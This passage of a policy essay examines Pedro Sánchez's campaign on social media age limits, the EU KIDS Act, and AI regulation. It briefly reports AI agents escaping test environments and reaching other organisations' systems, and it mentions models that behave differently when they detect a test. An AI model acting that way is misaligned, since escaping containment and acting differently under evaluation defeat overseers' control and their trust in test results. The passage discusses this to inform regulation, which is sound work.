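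Sánchez cited the under-16 rules as an achievement at Harvard on 24 September, although the deputies had not finished the text. They met again on 29 September and agreed to continue "in the coming weeks", according to Europa Press' *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales* (2026). Parliament was dissolved a week later.

The bill was not close to passing when the election stopped it. It still had to get through committee, win an absolute majority of 176 votes in Congress, and go to the Senate, where the People's Party had a majority and could have delayed it. At Harvard, Sánchez could fairly have said that Spain had proposed an age limit, but not yet that it had one.

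Felipe (2026) noted in *Estas son las leyes que decaen con el adelanto electoral* that the ban's fate now depends on whether the new parliament takes it up. A new government would have to start again with a new bill. The People's Party has claimed the age limit as its own idea, and together with the PSOE it has far more than the 176 seats needed for a majority, so the two could pass one without Vox. Vox, which generally treats Sánchez's rules for platforms as censorship, is less likely to support one. If the People's Party governs with Vox's votes, it may prefer a plain age limit or stronger parental controls to a law that also threatens executives with prosecution.

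### Did Europe follow Spain?

In Dubai, Sánchez also announced that Spain had joined five other European countries in what La Moncloa's English summary calls the "Coalition of the Digitally Disposed" (meaning "willing"), without naming the five. The six countries were to coordinate stricter and faster regulation of social platforms, but they cannot change EU law by themselves, and the Commission's own proposal soon mattered more.

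Von der Leyen announced that proposal, the EU KIDS Act, on 16 September 2026, and the Commission adopted it the next day. Children under 13 would have no access to social media, apart from child-friendly video through an account their parents control. At 13 and 14 they could have a "mini account" that a parent manages, with few contacts and a limit of one hour a day. They could open their own accounts at 15 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). For everyone under 18, platforms would have to remove endless scrolling, night-time notifications and feeds based on tracking.

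The Commission would also reverse the burden of proof, so platforms would have to show that their services are safe by design. In this respect the proposal resembles Spain's July amendments. The largest platforms would submit compliance plans, outside auditors would check them, and the Commission would finish investigations within 90 days. Smalley reported that fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual sales.

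Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sánchez recuerda que España impulsó la edad mínima para redes sociales* that Sánchez welcomed the announcement as a step against the tech oligarchs and recalled that Spain had pushed for a minimum age. He has a case, since the Spanish cabinet approved its draft five months before Australia's parliament passed the first national ban in November 2024. In spring 2025, Spain joined Greece and France in pressing for a common European age of digital adulthood.

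But several others did at least as much. Von der Leyen pointed to Australia's example in September 2025, when she promised to consult experts. Denmark used its EU presidency that autumn to get 25 of the 27 member states to sign a declaration on protecting minors online. In November 2025, more than two months before the Dubai speech, Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament, steered through a resolution asking for a minimum age of 16, or 13 with parental consent.

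France had the clearest influence on the final age. In July 2026 it became the first EU country to ban social media for under-15s, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* that, three days before the Commission presented its draft, the ages still in contention were 13, which its expert panel favoured, and 15, which France wanted. Spain was one of the first countries to push for a common age, but its choice of 16 was not in contention by then, and the Commission did not adopt it.

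Spain therefore still wants to set its own age limit. At a ministers' meeting on 20 November, it and Sweden asked to be allowed a higher limit than the EU's, while the Commission wanted the same one in every member state. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*, also reported that the Commission had put national laws on hold for 12 months to avoid overlaps, which delayed Austria's until July 2027. Greece's law is due to take effect in January, and the Commission must rule on France's for a second time in mid-December. If Spain had passed its law this autumn, it might have had to wait too.

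The Parliament and the member states are still working out their positions on the KIDS Act. Ireland, which now holds the EU presidency, has proposed blocking social media for at least eight hours every night for anyone who cannot prove they are over 18. *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (Meineck, 2026) reports that Ireland's draft hardly addresses the most disputed points, including the age limit and how to check it. Estonia opposes age limits altogether, and Germany considers 13 the right age.

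### Would a ban help teenagers?

Australia's ban, in force since 10 December 2025, is the best available test of such a policy. It requires platforms to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, and parents cannot consent to an exception. In January 2026 the Australian government said platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is roughly two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been duplicates or disused. The total therefore does not show how many children left the platforms.

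Researchers working for the Australian government later found that 61% of children aged 12 to 15 could still get into accounts on major platforms, Smalley reported. According to Sánchez Vera, some use VPNs, and others use software to make their faces look older or show the camera a photo of a parent. In September Australia doubled its maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. The ban may still have reduced use, since a child with a secret account may post less or have fewer friends on the platform.

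None of these figures measures wellbeing. Any effect on wellbeing will be hard to isolate because the ban began across Australia on the same day, so there is no similar group of Australian teenagers who weren't subject to it.

Research on adolescents gives little reason to expect a large average effect. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 young people and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing. This is a correlation, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

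*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer to a causal answer by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the median to roughly the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. The students were older than the children the bill covered, and Facebook had no short-video feed then. But the study measured the effect of a network reaching a whole community, so it is more relevant to a ban than an experiment in which one person logs off while their friends stay.

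José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, told Science Media Centre Spain that the evidence did not justify any particular age threshold, least of all one as high as 16. He thought academic pressure probably affected teenagers' mental health about ten times as much as social media did. He also warned that a ban could hurt young people who depend on social media for support, including sexual minorities and those with disabilities, and said that regulating the design of the networks would probably work better. Josep Maria Suelves, a public health researcher, made a similar point about tobacco, saying that making it less appealing may matter even more than forbidding its sale to minors.

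Supporters reasonably reply that a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few, such as a girl with an eating disorder whose feed keeps showing her content about eating disorders. They add that parents find it hard to refuse a child an account when everyone else in the class has one, and that a common limit spares them that argument. The Dutch representative at the November meeting conceded that a limit restricts freedom, but said access must stay limited until the networks are safe for children. Rego said she preferred to speak of regulation rather than prohibition, and that the platforms, not families, should carry the burden.

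The experts were reacting to the Dubai announcement, and the July amendments partly addressed their criticism by making access depend on platform design. The evidence supports this provision better than it supports an age limit of 16. A safer design would also help the many children who get round age checks, as long as the platform applied it to everyone or could still recognise those children as young.

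## How did he extend the argument to artificial intelligence?

Sánchez first raised AI in his campaign as an aside, in Madrid in February 2025. He complained of a "technology at the service of power and ideology" that also wanted to establish AI "without dissent", as La Moncloa summarised it. He was probably extending his complaint about feeds, since an owner who can bias a feed's ranking can also bias a chatbot's answers. But he promoted AI in the same speech, citing €150 million to help Spanish companies adopt it and the launch of ALIA, a publicly funded family of AI models in Spanish and the country's other official languages.

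By September 2025, his concerns had grown to include jobs, inequality, privacy and free expression. Speaking at the UN, he said AI is "unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, he was asking for AI to be slowed down.

### The case against Grok, TikTok and Instagram

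In Dubai on 3 February 2026, Sánchez said his government would work with the public prosecutor's office to investigate possible offences by Grok, TikTok and Instagram. La Moncloa's account of the speech does not specify the offences or include evidence.

Sánchez had an obvious reason, though. Around the New Year, X users had asked Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it had posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. On 17 February the Spanish cabinet asked prosecutors to investigate whether X, Meta and TikTok had committed crimes by creating and spreading AI-generated sexual images of children. Spain's criminal code covers realistic images of this kind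 even if no child posed for them.

The government can only ask the prosecutor general to act. The prosecutor general consults senior colleagues, decides whether to do so and gives the cabinet reasons. It is unclear how far prosecutors have taken the matter since. To get a company convicted, they would have to show that its managers committed the crime for its benefit, or that the managers seriously neglected to supervise employees who did.

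Of the three, Grok also fits Sánchez's restaurant comparison best. The DSA gives hosts limited protection for pictures that other people upload. When Grok makes a picture, the company's own software produces it, even if a user requested it, just as a restaurant cooks what a customer orders. The company would therefore find it much harder to claim that protection.

### New rules and new money

Sánchez described the dangers of AI more fully in a short speech at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February, which the government published as *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez* (2026). He said that extreme concentration of power, misuse by malicious actors and loss of human control were "real and growing" risks, and that existing safeguards fell short. He also mentioned AI's environmental impact and possible massive job losses.

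Only the first of these risks is about oligarchs. A criminal can misuse a model built by a public university, and engineers could lose control of a state's system as easily as a billionaire's. Breaking up the largest companies might spread power more widely without reducing the other two risks. It could also make them worse, because there would be more developers to supervise.

In New Delhi he proposed national laws and a global framework under the UN as remedies. In April he opened the first meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI, in the Spanish Congress, and asked for AI "governed by common rules for all" (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence*, 2026). In May his government presented an AI bill that largely applied the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. One example of a banned use in the government's slides, *Buen uso y gobernanza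 de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026), is a company analysing employees' faces, voices or gestures to decide who is "unmotivated" or "stressed".

Meanwhile, the government was paying companies to use more AI. At the end of August it awarded €180 million to 372 business projects, an average of nearly half a million euros each, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones* (2026). Seven in ten recipients were small or medium-sized firms.

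Sánchez combined the two policies in Plan IA360, which he presented on 21 September. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026) calls it a road map of concrete actions for the next 12 months. It has four parts, according to TIC's en la Web's *IA360 promete un contrato social con la IA* (2026), a sceptical article on a trade blog:

- infrastructure, including "sustainable" data centres;
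- faster adoption of AI by companies, with the aim that more than half of them will use it by 2030;
- governance, including closer supervision and stronger cybersecurity;
- a "social contract" on AI's effects, to be negotiated with employers, unions and political parties.

The plan would also adapt secondary and vocational education so that students learn to use AI critically, and it includes an observatory to track AI's effects on the labour market.

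The largest sum reported was €600 million for an "AI voucher" for small firms and the self-employed (Europa Press, *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones*, 2026). Spain has more than three million businesses, nearly all of them small. If each successful applicant received €2,000, the money would reach 300,000 of them, fewer than one in ten.

Most of this required no new law, because a government can award grants, set up an observatory and change what schools teach by decree. New duties for companies that sell or install AI, with fines for breaking them, would need an act of parliament or EU legislation. The social contract depended on talks that the government planned to call in October, according to Economía Digital's *Sánchez busca un gran pacto social* (2026), but parliament was dissolved on 6 October. To survive, the AI bill would have had to pass both chambers in little more than four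 months, including the summer recess. Since the election, Sánchez's caretaker government has not been allowed to send bills to Congress.

At the launch, Sánchez said that self-regulation "does not work", according to the headline of Euronews' *Sánchez planta cara a los "tecno-oligarcas" con un plan* (2026). He argued for strict rules so that AI would not be left solely to large technology companies and tech oligarchs, according to EITB's *Sánchez apuesta por un “gran acuerdo de país” sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Recent incidents supported his argument, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been admitting for months that their agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The companies' own precautions had failed. But the public learned about these failures partly because the companies admitted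 them, so a good law would punish concealment more heavily than the accident.

TIC's en la Web agreed with Sánchez about self-regulation but complained that his plan did little about it. The article found no mechanism "with teeth" against laboratories based outside Spain. It also warned that the voucher could lead thousands of small firms to connect their websites and customer records to American AI services before Spain had any credible supervision of them. A shop in Valencia that rents a model has no practical way of finding out what an agent did with its data, even though data protection law already makes the shop answerable for its customers' data. The article's suggestion that vouchers should depend on a minimum audit is sensible, and Spain could require one without waiting for Brussels because it would be spending its own money.

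In *Sánchez se refugia ahora en la IA*, a report for the right-wing outlet Libertad Digital, Barquin (2026) presented the plan as a refuge for a prime minister in trouble. Sánchez did have reasons to change the subject. His former transport minister had received a 24-year prison sentence in June, a court had convicted his brother of administrative misconduct in July, and in September a judge had ordered his wife to stand trial for influence-peddling, which she denies. The timing helps explain why he chose AI that month, but it isn't evidence about whether companies can regulate themselves.

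### Does he deter the investment he wants?

Sánchez has courted technology investors throughout the campaign. In New Delhi he promoted a bid led by Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company, to build one of the EU's AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. During his visit to Dubai, where he attacked the platforms, he also presented a Spanish investment fund to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, which has invested in xAI and TikTok's American business, so he was seeking capital from a backer of two of the services he wanted prosecutors to investigate.

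A country can reasonably want both investment and rules. The usual objection is that strict rules send investment elsewhere. At Harvard, Sánchez told his audience to ignore people who say deregulation makes a country more competitive, because "speed is useless if we are heading in the wrong direction" (translated from the government's press release, *Pedro Sánchez, en Harvard* (Gobierno de España, 2026)). That doesn't explain why an investor would choose Spain over Portugal if Spain's rules were stricter.

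A better answer to the objection is that the AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they built it, so a company cannot escape it by putting its data centre in Lisbon or Texas. The objection is stronger against rules that only Spain has. An executive who could face a Spanish prosecutor over a vaguely defined algorithm crime might well prefer to keep staff out of Madrid.

### The call to slow down

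Sánchez began his trip to the United States that week at the UN General Assembly in New York. Muñoz (2026), in *Sánchez se vuelca en EEUU contra los tecno-oligarcas*, had presented the trip in advance as a campaign for AI regulation. Sánchez made his most far-reaching reported remarks at Harvard's Institute of Politics on 24 September.

Sánchez began with Louis Brandeis, the jurist who opposed the great American monopolies and believed that shared prosperity required preventing large concentrations of economic power. He compared those monopolies with the new technological oligarchies. He said some of the algorithms behind technologies such as AI "are built to enslave us", and that a few men who despised democratic institutions controlled them. Europa Press' *Sánchez carga contra algoritmos hechos para "esclavizarnos" y sus propietarios* (2026) quotes him as saying that these technologies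 were becoming "our oracles, our parents, our teachers, our doctors".

He then compared the development of AI to a new nuclear race, in which private companies rather than states were building the most powerful capabilities "without transparency, without responsibility, without control". He said he wanted to control and supervise AI, not abolish it, and that governments should slow its development until they found a way to make it safe and direct it towards society's goals.

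Sánchez also accused the industry's leaders of being "perfectly willing to accept the likelihood of a major calamity" to move humanity to its next stage (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Spain Prime Minister Speaks on Future of AI, Corruption at IOP Forum*). This charge is better founded than most of what he said about social media. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies have continued to build more powerful models. They would reply that less careful rivals would carry on if they stopped. That may be true of each company separately, which is also the best argument for a rule that binds all of them.

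In the same talk he warned students not to let corporations blind them with "doom mongering". The warning is odd coming from someone who wants to slow AI down because it is dangerous. He may have meant that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. If so, the public needs someone other than the companies to measure the danger, which is a reason for the third-party oversight he also backed.

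He also supported wider reporting requirements and limits on AI's ability to improve itself. Reports of the speech do not say who would have to slow down, how anyone would measure the slowdown or who would check it.

Sánchez said the United States had 75 to 80% of the world's computing capacity and China about 15%, with the EU in single digits. By those figures, if Europe slowed down alone, at least nine-tenths of the capacity would be unaffected. He said that all countries must act at once, and he spoke of an agreement on regulation. But he proposed no terms that Washington or Beijing might accept, and Spain has little to offer either in return.

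Governments could slow AI development by capping the computing power that a company may use to train one model. Inspectors could check this fairly well, because training requires large data centres that use a lot of electricity, but companies would keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Governments could instead limit AI self-improvement, which would address the fear of losing control more directly. They would have to draw a line between an engineer who uses AI to write code and an AI that designs its own successor, and there are many stages in between. Or regulators could forbid the release of a model until it passed certain tests. That would protect customers, but a company could still use the model internally to build the next one.

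Each of these would also need a definition of "safe". Nobody can yet prove that an advanced model will never do serious harm, so applying Sánchez's words literally could result in a permanent ban. A workable rule would list specific dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out what evidence would be enough to proceed.

The nuclear comparison helps a little here, though perhaps not in the way he meant. Arms control treaties worked between states that could count each other's missiles, whereas anyone with access to a trained model can copy it onto a disk. Civil nuclear power is closer to the case he described, because private companies run many reactors. They need a licence to start one, and the regulator can shut it down. Sánchez could have proposed the same arrangement for the largest AI models, which would have settled most of the questions he left open.

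### Is there really no control?

The phrase "without control" was not literally true in the EU when he said it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

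But the Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and it largely excludes research and testing before that point. A race to develop AI takes place during that earlier period, and the companies' agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. Sánchez's claim is therefore much closer to the truth about developing AI than about selling it.

Spain also has an AI supervisory agency, AESIA, which he praised at Harvard as the first in Europe. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. But the government's AI bill also contained a system of fines, which suggests that those powers still needed a firmer basis in Spanish law. The agency supervises how people use AI in Spain, so it could act against an employer who scans workers' faces,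 but only the European Commission can enforce the rules on the general-purpose model that the employer's system is built on.

### From the feed to the model

Sánchez's extension of his argument from social media to AI is easiest to follow where the owners are the same. Musk controls X and Grok, and Meta and Google have large platforms as well as AI models. In both industries, a few companies keep their systems secret and take the profits, while the public bears much of the risk. Sánchez's principle that "those who create the risk" and benefit from it should be responsible for it applies equally well to both.

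His description of platform owners fits the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic less well. Neither company grew out of a social network, and their leaders have often asked for some regulation. They may be insincere, but they do not obviously despise democratic institutions, and the danger of a powerful model does not depend on their character.

AI can also do harm faster. A feed does its damage gradually, by changing what millions of people see, and an inspector who finds a fault can usually order a change before the next election. An AI agent can break into a hospital's computers in an afternoon, possibly before the company has released it, so an inspection after release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

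Inspecting AI models would also differ from inspecting feeds. Inspectors can examine a feed by experimenting with its ranking, as researchers have done on X. To test a model for dangerous abilities, they have to give it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong instructions or too little time. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. ECAT's staff know how to audit recommendation algorithms, but that experience would only partly help them test models.

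Sánchez's argument about platform algorithms applies best to chatbots as a source of news and advice. He said at Harvard that about 70% of young people use them to resolve their doubts. A feed shows a user several posts from different people, but a chatbot usually gives one confident answer, so its owner could favour one party with less chance of anyone noticing. Inspectors could check for this by asking a chatbot the same political questions thousands of times, in different words and languages, and again after every update. They would not need the company's code, and Spain could pay a university to start immediately.
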